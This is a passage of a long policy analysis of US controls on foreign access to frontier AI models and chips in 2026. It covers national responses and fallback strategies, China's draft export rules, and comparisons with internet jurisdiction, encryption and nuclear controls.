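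Some operators may have a more serious problem, because BIS maintains that an October 2023 rule already required a license for chips if a restricted company was going to use more than half of a data center's computing power remotely. BIS says this control "is not, and has never been" limited to companies that receive the chips themselves, and it urges anyone who broke it to come forward. National Law Review mocks BIS for discovering a three-year-old prohibition, and Morrison Foerster calls this part of the rule contestable. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*, BIS told genuine data center operators earlier in 2026 that they didn't have to stop using chips they already had. An operator in Malaysia could reasonably have taken that as approval.

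BIS also included customers that work for restricted companies. Suppose a Singapore start-up with no Chinese owners rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to train a model for a company in Shenzhen. The start-up isn't restricted, but BIS counts the computing power as provided "for" the Shenzhen company, so a supplier that knows about the arrangement needs a license. According to Holland & Knight, the same reasoning applies to a customer that takes part in such training or supplies finished models to a restricted company.

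The last category could affect American laboratories. If OpenAI or Google rents a data center in Singapore, runs its models there and sells the answers to Alibaba's local unit, it is arguably a customer that provides models to a restricted company. BIS made no exception for American operators in this part of the rule. The category would apply only if the sales accounted for more than 12 million TPP, and it isn't clear how BIS would measure one customer's share of a system that serves millions. The laboratory could also avoid the issue by running the models in the United States. National Law Review points out that chips in an American data center have never been exported, so the rule doesn't cover computing power rented there.

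### The five added countries

Apart from the data center provision, the rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where sending advanced chips requires a BIS license, whoever the customer is. Holland & Knight's list also includes the United Arab Emirates, but the requirement there is older. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, BIS moved the country to a more favorable group in July 2026 but kept the license requirement for advanced chips, with exceptions for approved government agencies and companies. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) treats the November text on the Emirates as a continuation of the July rule, which seems right.

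In the five new countries, recipients with an American headquarters or parent don't need a license if the supplier files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep importing chips for its Malaysian data centers, but it must still follow the limit on serving restricted companies. BIS chose these countries because it saw a high risk that chips sent there would end up with prohibited users, and it can add more.

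BIS depends heavily on foreign operators to enforce these rules. A supplier must obtain information about how a data center screens its customers. If the operator refuses or cannot provide it, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use, so most suppliers will not ship. Operators that want more American chips therefore have a strong reason to cooperate, but those that already have all the chips they need have less reason to.

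Libnanews' *Como as restrições dos EUA mudam para os clientes* reports that the US government also put seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on a trade blacklist because of the risk that they would divert advanced computing equipment. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions, and that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. The rule has been in force for only about two weeks, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

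The US government allows some chip sales to China itself. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026), BIS considers licenses for certain less powerful chips case by case. A company's sales of each product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to American customers, and the Chinese buyer must screen its remote users.

### Which routes matter most

Open-weight models weaken a ban on hosted access more than any other way around it, because anyone can use them, including ordinary foreign users who would never set up a false account. In December 2026, such a ban would put most foreign users about three months behind, which is a real loss but much smaller than losing frontier AI altogether. The ban would have roughly twice the effect in hacking.

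Subsidiaries and resellers come second. They give barred users immediate access to the restricted model itself, but few would go to the trouble, and the provider can cut them off when it finds them. If officials mainly want to stop a foreign intelligence service, this route should come first, because such a service is best able to disguise itself. Checks on a short list of approved organizations would at least reduce the number of organizations a spy could use as cover.

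Distillation ranks third because it depends on the same disguised accounts and takes months to produce results. Its effects eventually reach everyone, since several of the laboratories that Anthropic accused of it publish their models' weights. If a ban stopped distillation, open models might fall further behind, but nobody outside the laboratories knows by how much.

Renting chips undermines a ban on hosted access less than the other ways around it do. Without model weights, rented chips cannot quickly give a barred user Fable's abilities, and a barred user who has open weights needs far fewer chips than the November rule's threshold. The rule makes more sense as a way to slow down Chinese laboratories that want to train frontier models. If those laboratories then publish weaker models, the rule could indirectly help a future ban on hosted access.

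Before issuing an order, officials can find out how much existing open models reduce its value by giving the best one the task that alarmed them in the model they plan to restrict. Anthropic made that comparison with Kimi K2.7 in June, but only after the order.

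## Reducing dependence on American models

Foreign governments and companies cannot stop Washington from issuing another order like the one in June, and can only limit their losses if it does.

### What governments said and what they funded

The leaders of the G7 countries met at Évian-les-Bains in France three days after the order. At a lunch with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, objected that Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight. He argued that doing so would hurt American AI companies as well as the countries that rely on them, according to National Law Review. Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reported that he welcomed American officials' recognition of the danger of frontier models but called their reaction "strictly nationalist".

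India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, argued that democracies need free access to frontier AI to protect their critical infrastructure, according to 24 Канал's *Цей наказ Трампа налякав світ*, a Ukrainian report that cites the Financial Times. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but Canada would make a mistake if it didn't learn the lesson and diversify. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly, and said both sides would gain if the EU used the best models.

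The angriest statements came from politicians who weren't speaking for a government. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said Europe needed its own models or would face "digital colonization", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, wrote that British hospitals had been piloting Fable, though it had been public for only three days.

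Macron came closest to committing money, promising that France would increase funding for its own AI industry in case international cooperation broke down. France also announced that it would replace Palantir, an American data analysis company, with a French supplier, and cited the Anthropic order. Palantir doesn't make frontier models, so this did not help French users of Claude.

The largest sums in the European announcements have little to do with the order. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, plans to spend up to €75 billion on French data centers. However, Stanciuc (2026) points out in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* that Macron's plans rely on other people's money. The European Commission had already presented plans for "gigafactories", very large computing centers for AI, and had proposed laws to support European cloud and chip companies.

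The Netherlands, India, Canada and Britain had also committed public money to AI before June 2026. The Netherlands put €13.5 million into a Dutch language model in 2023. In 2024, India approved about $1.2 billion for its national AI program and Canada set aside up to C$2 billion for computing. Britain promised up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit in 2025. These governments designed their programs mainly to support local researchers and companies, before Washington had ever switched off a commercial model.

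### Six ways to prepare

Sovereign AI is AI capacity that a country can keep running without another government's consent. Governments and companies can get closer to it in six main ways, each of which leaves someone else with some control.

| Option | Cost | Capability lost | What could still cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second American supplier | Software changes and repeated testing | Usually little | An order or informal request that covers both suppliers |
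| Contract terms | Legal work, perhaps a higher price | None while the service runs | Any binding US order |
| Open-weight model run locally | Servers and staff | About three months of progress, more in hacking | Nothing for a copy already downloaded; Beijing, Washington or the developer for the next version |
| National or regional model | Hundreds of millions of dollars, repeatedly | Probably a lot | Loss of chips or of the foreign model it builds on |
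| Data center on home soil | Millions to billions | None by itself | The provider withdrawing its model; limits on new chips |
| Negotiated guarantee | Diplomatic effort and perhaps concessions | None if it holds | A change of mind in Washington |

A second American supplier would have solved most customers' problem on June 12, because OpenAI's models were still available. Anthropic's older models were too, so many customers only needed to change a setting. But on June 26 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 organizations at the government's request, and for the next five days ordinary foreign customers could use neither company's newest model. A second American supplier protects customers well against an order aimed at one company, but does little to help if officials are worried about an ability that all the best models have.

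A contract can't oblige an American provider to break American law. A clause promising 90 days' notice would have been useless in June, when Anthropic got only 90 minutes' notice. A customer can still negotiate for things the provider would be free to deliver, such as a refund of prepaid fees, continued access to older models and a copy of its own data. Software buyers sometimes ask for escrow, in which a third party holds the source code and releases it if the supplier stops providing the service. A frontier developer is very unlikely to agree to this for its weights, which are its most valuable asset, and the release might itself need an export license.

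Running an open-weight model locally gives the strongest protection because nobody can withdraw the copy. Alex Stamos, security chief at the company Corridor, said after the order that firms were rushing to sign backup contracts with non-American companies that offer open-weight models. A server for a large model costs roughly $300,000, and its owner needs staff who can keep it secure. Renting the same model through an American cloud is cheaper but loses much of the protection. For example, the Chinese developer Z.ai offers its models on Amazon's cloud, and an American order could stop Amazon from serving them to foreigners.

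A national model costs much more. Using the threshold of 10^26 operations from the abandoned Biden rule, and the H100 chip at 40% of its peak speed:

- Computing time: 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 990 trillion operations per second) ≈ 250 billion seconds, or 70 million chip-hours.
- Cost at $2 per chip-hour: $140 million.

That pays for one successful final training run. Salaries, data, experiments and failed runs cost extra, and the country would have to keep paying because American companies release new models every few months. Britain or India could afford it, but doing it once would probably not let either match the American leaders. According to National Law Review, American and Chinese organizations hold about nine-tenths of the world's frontier computing capacity, and France's Mistral is the only company elsewhere consistently described as near the frontier. It rates Mistral's flagship as a strong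 open-weight model, not a frontier one.

Many governments save money by starting from someone else's open weights. American models underlie more than a third of the sovereign projects that do this. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore moved its SEA-LION model to a Qwen base as well. National Law Review concludes that such a model inherits the legal exposure of its base and "does not escape the choice". That is slightly overstated, because Alibaba can't take back the weights Singapore has already downloaded. Singapore can keep running its current model and depends on China only for improvements. South Korea seems to have wanted more independence, since it reportedly dropped the company Naver from its national program for using components that others had trained.

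A domestic data center gives local courts authority over the machines and a country somewhere to run open weights. It doesn't protect access to hosted models, because Anthropic can withdraw Claude from a server in Paris as easily as from one in Virginia. The operator also has to buy chips, and American companies design most of the advanced ones. In April 2025 BIS used a private letter to require a license for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China "for the indefinite future". Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, and BIS reversed its position in July without publishing anything.

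Commerce also claims some authority over chips that foreigners have already bought. Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, a foreign operator may need new permission for installed chips if it starts providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). A French data center with no such customers can ignore this for now, but a US agency has still placed a condition on the use of machines in France.

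Governments can also negotiate for guaranteed access. G7 leaders discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. In the version an anonymous diplomat described, national governments and cybersecurity agencies would vet applicants before they got a model, according to Brasil 247's *Macron articula alternativa ao bloqueio de Trump a modelos de IA*, which cites Bloomberg. Macron expected progress within weeks. In September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got Mythos 5 after its own long talks with Anthropic.

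A guarantee is worth more if the United States writes it into a published rule, but that takes time. The United States, Britain and Australia announced AUKUS, their defense technology partnership, in September 2021. The State Department took until August 2024 to exempt approved British and Australian users from many of its arms export licenses, with some technologies excluded. At their present pace, AI companies would release about a dozen generations of models in three years. A later administration could still repeal the rule, though it would have to do so publicly.

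### What Beijing could withhold

The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so a company that adopts them to escape the US government's control may come to depend on the Chinese government instead. In July, Chinese officials discussed limits on overseas access to the country's best models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). They also discussed harsher penalties for stealing AI technology. Concern about American models such as Mythos had made the officials keener to protect China's own.

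China's Commerce Ministry published draft export rules in October. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), they would restrict exports of the weights and source code of certain models. The rules would cover models trained on "important data" that have at least 2 trillion parameters, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, and models that rank in the world's top ten on measures including performance and use. Important data broadly means information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or the public. Running a covered model on a server abroad would count as an export. Since October 16, companies have also had to register exports of the technologies in the draft, even for deals already under way.

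The ministry's plan is nearly the reverse of Lutnick's June order, which cut off foreigners who used models on Anthropic's servers. The ministry would let Chinese companies serve foreigners through apps and websites but would control the weights. This would matter little to a French company that sends its questions to a server in China, but a great deal to one that wants to be independent, because it would need the weights to run the model itself.

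Beijing's draft doesn't cover open-source technology that is already public, and the ministry promises simplified procedures, such as automatic licenses, for exports involving open-source AI. For now, foreign users can probably keep downloading most Chinese models. But exporters would still need those automatic licenses, and the ministry could stop granting them. Alibaba also plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, so more of the best models are likely to exceed the size threshold.

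The ministry gives a reason similar to the one American officials gave in June, that hostile groups could use advanced models to attack critical infrastructure. It says the measures aren't aimed at any country. Even if foreign users believe this, they may still face the same problem, because they would have no say in when the Chinese government decides that a model is too dangerous to share.

A company can reduce this risk by downloading models before it needs them and testing them on its own hardware. It should keep both an American open model and a Chinese one. The American one is further behind, but its developer can't recall it either. The American model may also be the safer legal choice for a foreign bank with a branch in New York, since National Law Review warns that companies exposed to US export controls can violate them in how they deal with a Chinese model.

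### A bank that loses its model

Suppose a French bank uses Fable to check 20,000 documents every working day, such as loan papers and disputed payments. Fable settles 95% of them and passes the remaining 1,000 to staff, who can handle 1,500 a day. The bank can let 3,000 cases wait before it starts to miss legal deadlines. If it lost Fable overnight, its ability to meet those deadlines would depend on how many documents its fallback could settle.

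- No fallback: 20,000 cases go to staff, who clear 1,500. The backlog grows by 18,500 a day and passes 3,000 within two hours.
- A fallback that settles 91%: 1,800 cases go to staff. The backlog grows by 300 a day and reaches 3,000 after ten working days.
- A fallback that settles 92.5%: 1,500 cases go to staff, and the bank can carry on indefinitely.

Fable was offline for 12 working days in June, so a bank with the 91% fallback would have started missing deadlines the day before Lutnick withdrew the order. A difference of 1.5 percentage points determines whether the bank can meet its deadlines throughout such an outage. No public benchmark can measure so small a difference on one bank's documents, so the bank has to measure it on a few thousand old cases with known correct outcomes.

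The bank should also count the cases the fallback settles wrongly, because these never reach the staff's queue. If Fable gets 0.5% of its settled cases wrong and the fallback 1%, the bank makes about 95 mistakes a day with Fable and 182 with the fallback, a difference of more than 1,000 over 12 working days. The bank might do better to use the fallback only for simple payment queries and have staff read the loan papers, even though the queue would grow faster.

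The bank has to test compatibility and speed as well as accuracy. Programmers usually adjust their instructions to one model, and another may return answers in a form that the bank's software can't read. If each document needs 1,000 tokens of output, the bank must generate 20 million tokens in an eight-hour day, or almost 700 a second, which may be too many for a local server that easily handles ten test users. The bank also has to find out whether its fraud-detection supplier or translation service uses the same model.

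European law already requires some of this work. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to EU banks since January 2025, a bank needs an exit plan for every technology supplier that supports a critical or important function, and it must test its continuity plans at least once a year. Its contracts for those functions must include a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running. An American provider that received an order like Lutnick's could not honor that clause without breaking US law, so an exit plan that relies on the transition period would not work in that case.

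The bank's cheapest fallback is an older model from the same provider, which would have worked in June. An OpenAI model would still work if an order covered all of Anthropic's models, and a local open-weight model would still work if an order covered all American hosted models. The local server only needs to be big enough for the work the bank can't stop. The bank should send perhaps 5% of its ordinary documents to each fallback throughout the year, so that accounts, security approvals and software are ready, and run a whole working day without Fable at least once.

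### The American offer

The US government has responded to foreign worries about dependence by helping companies sell more American AI abroad. Trump signed Executive Order 14320 in July 2025 to promote exports of American AI technology and "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". The Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose packages that a foreign buyer could install as a complete system.

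Each package must include hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. According to Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026), Americans must own at least 51% of the company that supplies the model, and a package is presumed to meet the hardware requirement if 51% of its hardware's value comes from US manufacturing. Chinese companies can't take part, and the package can't contain Chinese technology in any key layer.

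Commerce received 78 applications by the June 30 deadline, according to its export promotion agency, the International Trade Administration (2026). On November 16 it chose 33 consortia, led by 19 companies including Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce. American diplomats will offer the consortia's packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the consortia get faster reviews of export licenses and priority referrals for federal financing. They don't get a contract, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*, so each still has to find a customer. Since November 30, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal, supplying only the parts the buyer wants.

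Financing may matter more than diplomacy to poorer countries. Trump's order lists direct loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance among the available tools. A ministry that can't pay for a data center at once might borrow from the US government and repay over many years. Chinese suppliers backed by state banks can already offer this kind of financing.

In November The Wall Street Journal reported a plan to name more than two dozen companies as "national champions", among them Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI* lists the expected benefits as quicker export licenses, government support abroad and access to federal financing. The export program offers the same benefits, so "national champions" may be another name for the companies in it. But three days after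 Commerce announced the consortia, Stan still described the naming as yet to happen. If Anthropic is named, the government will be helping to sell the models of a company whose foreign customers it cut off in June.

A government can promote exports and keep the power to stop them without contradicting itself. The United States has sold fighter aircraft to allies for decades, although those allies depend on it for spare parts and software. They keep buying because they expect the United States to withhold parts and software only in extreme cases. Similarly, BIS said in November that it wanted the world to adopt American technology for "legitimate commercial purposes" while stopping uses that threaten US security.

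Lutnick's June order weakened that expectation because it cut off both allies and adversaries within hours, and he published no criteria for future cutoffs. Macron told reporters that nobody would buy American AI if it might be shut off at any moment. He exaggerated, since companies often buy from suppliers that might fail them, but careful companies keep a fallback. The best fallback that Washington can't withdraw is often a Chinese open-weight model, so the order gave companies a reason to adopt the technology that the export program is meant to displace.

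The benefits that Commerce advertises, such as faster license review, go mostly to sellers, and none ensures that buyers will keep their access. Officials could promise buyers of approved packages a minimum notice period and commit to cutting off existing systems only if they have evidence against the buyer or the danger is immediate. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argued the day before the June order that the program should serve as economic statecraft and not just approve deals that companies would make anyway. A promise of continued access would fit that aim, because no company can make it on its own.

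Such a promise would limit what officials could do in an emergency, and they would probably insist on an exception for dangerous new abilities. They could reduce the risk by approving packages built on models that have been in use for several months. Buyers would give up the newest version for a steadier supply, which many hospitals and banks would prefer. Promoting exports while keeping an unlimited power to end them is a poor strategy, because each use of that power makes the next sale harder. Export loans would give Washington another reason for restraint, because a foreign ministry that lost a system it had borrowed to buy might well stop repaying the US government.

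## Judging whether AI should be borderless

In the 1990s, lawyers and activists argued about whether governments could enforce borders on the internet. Much of today's debate about AI and borders repeats that argument. That argument leads to different answers for a model on a company's servers and a model that anyone can download.

### Borders on the early internet

In February 1996, John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, was angered by a new American law that punished indecent speech online. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, Barlow (1996) told the world's governments that they had "no sovereignty where we gather". He reasoned that governments keep order by physical force, and identities online "have no bodies". He also argued that no government could stop an idea from spreading, because copying cost nothing. He admitted that governments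 would go on ruling people's bodies, which was a large concession, since everyone online is also physically in some country.

Two lawyers gave the idea a more careful form that year. Johnson and Post (1996), in *Law And Borders*, started from four reasons why location matters in law:

- A government can coerce only the people and things within its reach.
- An act usually affects people nearby more than people far away.
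- The people a law binds are mostly the people the government answers to.
- A traveler who crosses a border knows that different rules now apply.

They argued that the internet weakens all four. For example, a website hosted in Brazil affects Brazilians no more than a website hosted in Belgium does. They thought attempts to stop information at a border were "likely to prove futile", at least in countries that wanted to take part in world trade, because users could make a connection appear to come from somewhere else. They wanted governments to let online communities write most of their own rules, except where a government had "vital and localized interests" to protect.

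Goldsmith (1998), in *Against Cyberanarchy*, replied that online dealings still connect people in one country with people in another, as mail and telephone calls do. He agreed that a government can punish only people it can get hold of or whose property it can seize. But it can also make an activity harder by putting pressure on local intermediaries, such as internet providers, equipment makers and the banks that handle payments. Some people will still get around these measures, but Goldsmith pointed out that hardly any law works perfectly, and that a law only has to make the activity hard enough. He argued that states could regulate the internet and had the right to, but took no position on whether they should. Post (2002), in *Against "Against Cyberanarchy"*, answered that rules designed for occasional cross-border disputes work badly when almost everything online crosses a border.

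By 2006 Goldsmith had several real cases to cite. The best known in *Who Controls the Internet?* (Goldsmith and Wu, 2006) is a French case against Yahoo. In 2000 a Paris court ordered the company to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its American site. Yahoo said it couldn't tell where its users were. Experts told the court that Yahoo could identify about 70% of French users from their network addresses, and about 90% if it also asked people to declare their nationality. The judge accepted this and gave Yahoo three months to comply. Yahoo had assets in France and couldn't ignore the order, so it removed the auctions worldwide.

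In another case, a company put servers on Sealand, an old platform in the North Sea, to host material that governments elsewhere objected to. Gannon recounts in *The Middle Lane on the Information Superhighway* that the operators still needed credit-card companies, telephone carriers and internet providers, all of which were in some government's territory. Goldsmith and Wu similarly argued that China's filters put a democratic movement at a disadvantage even though skilled users get past them, because most people don't try.

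Movius (2007) criticized the book for using Barlow as a straw man and for too quickly dismissing users who evade controls. She also pointed out that Yahoo had applied the strictest country's law to everyone, including Americans who could legally have bought the items, instead of using the location technology.

### How hosted models and open weights differ

Goldsmith's argument fits hosted models even better than it fitted the internet. When France tried to control what a foreign company sent into the country, it had to threaten the company's French assets. The US government was trying to control what left the country, and Anthropic's headquarters, most of its staff and many of its servers were in the United States, so the government didn't need an intermediary. The models were off within five hours of Lutnick's letter.

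Both cases also ended with a company withdrawing something worldwide because it could not or would not sort its users. The French judge accepted a filter that would miss one user in ten and allowed three months to build it, while Lutnick allowed no errors and no time to comply.

Officials chose to end the order on June 30 and got commitments from Anthropic in exchange. Some critics concluded from the reversal that such a control can't last, and *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the government found the restriction hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. Other models certainly made the order less useful, but nobody evaded it by getting into Fable, because Anthropic had switched Fable off.

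Johnson and Post were therefore wrong about power, at least for hosted models. Their other three points hold up better. A software flaw that a user in Paris finds with Fable can be used to damage a computer in Ohio or Osaka, so her location is a poor guide to where the harm would fall. She has no vote in American elections, had no warning that an American official might end her access, and had done nothing to cause it. The American interest in protecting power grids from hackers is clearly vital, but it is harder to call that interest localized, because the order covered every foreigner and every kind of question.

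Barlow's remark about free copying describes open weights almost exactly. In 2016 he still stood by his declaration and offered the copyright wars as evidence, according to Wired's *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence*. Napster, the first popular music-sharing service, kept a central index of files, and a US court shut it down in 2001. Later networks had no central index, and the record companies never managed to close them all. Hosted models have a central point of control, as Napster did, but people can keep copying published weights, as they did with music files.

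Weights need physical machines to run on. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights the company published on July 27, 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). Storing them at half a byte each takes at least 18 H100 chips, or in practice three servers that cost roughly $900,000 together. Most people will therefore use the model through a hosting company, and any government can regulate the hosting companies in its own territory. The US government could forbid American cloud companies to run Kimi K3, but it could not stop a company in Nairobi or Dubai from running the model on chips the company already owns. Restrictions on an open model therefore work only where the local government wants them, and hosting companies in a single country that allows them can serve users in every country that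 doesn't block access.

Open weights are hard to govern once they are published, but until then the developer is within some government's reach. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, the former Trump official who had by then joined OpenAI, called the open approach a risk that makes AI "ungovernable". Ball also said he was surprised that the Chinese state still let companies publish models this good. His surprise makes sense only if Beijing could stop them, and the export rules it drafted in October suggest that Beijing thinks it can.

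### What encryption and nuclear technology show

Export controls have worked far worse on software and data than on physical goods, according to Sherman's *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (2026). Encryption is the usual example. The United States treated all cryptographic products as munitions until 1983, when it began to make exceptions, according to a 1996 National Academies report.

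American companies could freely sell most foreign customers only encryption products with keys of up to 56 bits, which a journalist, Chalmers, called "as weak as water". A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found the right one in under three days.

The US government relaxed its encryption export controls in stages. In 1998 it eased the rules for banks, insurers and American subsidiaries abroad, and in September 1999 it announced that companies could export keys of any length to most customers after a technical review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The final rules, issued on January 14, 2000, kept the ban on sales to seven countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism. The computer industry saw the rules as a victory, according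 to Diffie and Landau's *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000). International rules moved in the same direction. The 1998 revision of the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which exporting countries coordinate their controls, left publicly available encryption software unrestricted, according to Koops's *Crypto Law Survey*. American rules now treat published AI model weights similarly.

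The controls failed mainly because the mathematics was public. Whitfield Diffie, the first author of the 2000 paper, had helped publish the central idea in 1976, and British government mathematicians had secretly found it a few years earlier. Anyone with a personal computer could run the software, and programmers in any country could write it. *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (Solicitors Journal, 2026) explains that by the 1990s the restrictions hurt American companies without protecting American secrets. It adds that frontier AI is different because the provider keeps the model on its own servers and the model usually needs a data center to run.

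Control over nuclear weapons has lasted. The United States stopped helping Britain's weapons program after the Second World War and resumed only in the 1950s, after Britain had built its own bomb, according to the Economist editorial in The Straits Times. The Soviet Union built a bomb four years after the United States did. Secrecy failed about as fast as it did for encryption, yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

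Unlike an AI model, a nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A country has to produce this material in expensive plants that are hard to hide, so inspectors can look for them. Both superpowers also backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which gave other countries a reason to join by promising help with civilian uses of nuclear technology, such as medicine and electricity.

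| Technology | Secrecy | Cost to a newcomer | Independent invention | Result of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong encryption | Methods public from 1976 | A personal computer | Easy in many countries | Largely abandoned by 2000 |
| Nuclear weapons | Physics public, designs secret | Billions, for plants that are hard to hide | Soviet Union in four years, Britain in seven | Nine countries have them |
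| Hosted frontier model | Weights secret, general methods widely known | Hundreds of millions of dollars, repeatedly | Rivals months behind | Works at once, but loses value as rivals catch up |
| Open-weight model | None after release | Servers, or a small fee to a host | Unnecessary, since anyone can copy it | Almost none after release |

Frontier AI is expensive to make, like nuclear weapons, but easy to copy, like encryption software. A country that steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it, whereas a country that steals a bomb design must still enrich its own uranium. A control on AI can therefore seem effective for years and then fail within hours if someone steals the weights.

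Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, doubts that secrecy will last. In Rev's transcript *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, he compared the discovery of deep learning, the method behind today's models, to the discovery of an element, and said that its basic principles would one day "fit on a T-shirt". He expected lasting advantages to come mainly from having more computing infrastructure. If he is right, chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, and controls on them will last longer than controls on models.

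The nuclear bargain also needed the cooperation of America's main rival. A column in Business Standard says Washington's restrictions will work only if the companies comply, the technology doesn't leak, and nobody copies it, which it calls "fairly stringent assumptions". The second and third depend largely on China. If Beijing keeps letting companies publish strong models, the US restrictions can delay foreign users by a few months. If it stops them, the two governments together could control access to frontier AI quite tightly, though neither would be doing so to benefit users in third countries.

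### The case for treating AI as a utility

Goldsmith was right to separate whether a border holds from whether it should exist, because a border that holds for only a few months may still be worth having, and one that holds for decades may be unjust.

People who want AI to be open to all countries often compare it to electricity, most prominently Altman. On March 11, 2026, he said OpenAI sees a future where "intelligence is a utility like electricity or water", which people buy "on a meter". His remark was about pricing. He wanted to build enough capacity that nobody would think twice about using AI, and he warned that a shortage would raise prices until AI mostly went to the rich. Dellinger (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*, thought the remark evoked a nightmare in which people couldn't pay their intelligence bill.

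Altman came closer to a claim about countries on September 2, when he told representatives of the G20 economies that refusing AI would be about as bad an idea as refusing electricity a century ago. "You have to use it," he said, according to IANS's *Rejecting AI like rejecting electricity* (2026). Howard Lutnick, who had cut off every foreign user of Fable less than three months earlier, sat beside him on the stage. If Altman is right about how much countries need AI, they have more reason to worry about who can cut off their access to it.

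But Altman doesn't want AI to be borderless. *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (Stan, 2026) describes his argument, which he has made since 2024, for "democratic AI", in which the United States and its allies build the technology and spread its benefits before authoritarian governments can use it to extend their power. In March he said that decisions about AI belong to "the will of the people working through the democratic process", but he didn't say which people. A Kenyan who uses ChatGPT has no vote in American elections, so a decision made democratically in the United States can still be imposed on her.

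The strongest argument for open access is that foreign users have come to rely on American AI. Trump ordered his officials in July 2025 to promote exports of American AI, and American companies have spent years persuading foreign hospitals, banks and ministries to build their work around it. Encouraging people to depend on a product and then withdrawing it overnight is a more serious wrong than never selling it to them, which may be no wrong at all. The companies' contracts make this worse. Solicitors Journal reports that providers often treat a government order as excusing them from providing the service, while the customer usually still has to pay. Emmanuel Macron and Narendra Modi both made versions of the reliance argument after the June order.

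Equal treatment is a weaker argument but still a serious one. A nurse in Kisumu and a nurse in Cleveland who ask Fable the same question present the same risk, so nationality is a poor reason to answer only one of them. Altman told the G20 representatives that AI "should be an equalising force in the world". But governments routinely favor their own citizens in welfare, education and consular help, and few people object, so advocates of equal access have to explain why AI is different. The most likely explanation is that a foreigner's use of a hosted model takes very little from Americans, as long as there are enough chips for everyone.

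Openness also has practical benefits for the United States. The Economist notes that Europe's payments to America for intellectual property have risen fivefold over the past decade. Froman sees a conflict between getting allies to build on American technology and the risk of sharing its most powerful parts. Prospect's *Trump's Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) warns that bans may lead other governments to build their own tools from Chinese code. Mint's *AI in the grip of state control?* calls it a paradox that the United States would restrict foreign researchers after building its lead partly on global talent.

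Many American companies accept at least part of this reasoning. According to News Anyway, 32 companies and organizations, including Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed a letter in the summer urging policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. Google added its support a day later, and Anthropic was the only major frontier developer that did not support it. Most of the signers, though, have never said that foreigners have a right to use their hosted models.

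### The case for borders

A hosted model can help a user in one country harm people in another. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, spread to about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The worm used a hacking tool that had leaked from the National Security Agency. This is good evidence for limiting who has such tools. It is also evidence for helping foreign defenders, because many of the victims hadn't installed a patch that Microsoft had published two months earlier.

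Anthropic puts more weight on the danger from rivals than OpenAI does. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter controls on chip exports, and since September 2025 the company has refused to serve organizations under Chinese control anywhere in the world. Altman agrees that authoritarian governments are a threat but is readier to tolerate misuse by individuals. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, reports Altman's view that AI's benefits justify some harm. In *Шефът на OpenAI*, a fuller account in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, he opposes leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies, even if that would prevent large hacks, fraud and other misuse. He does not extend this tolerance to the worst scenarios, such as humanity losing control of AI.

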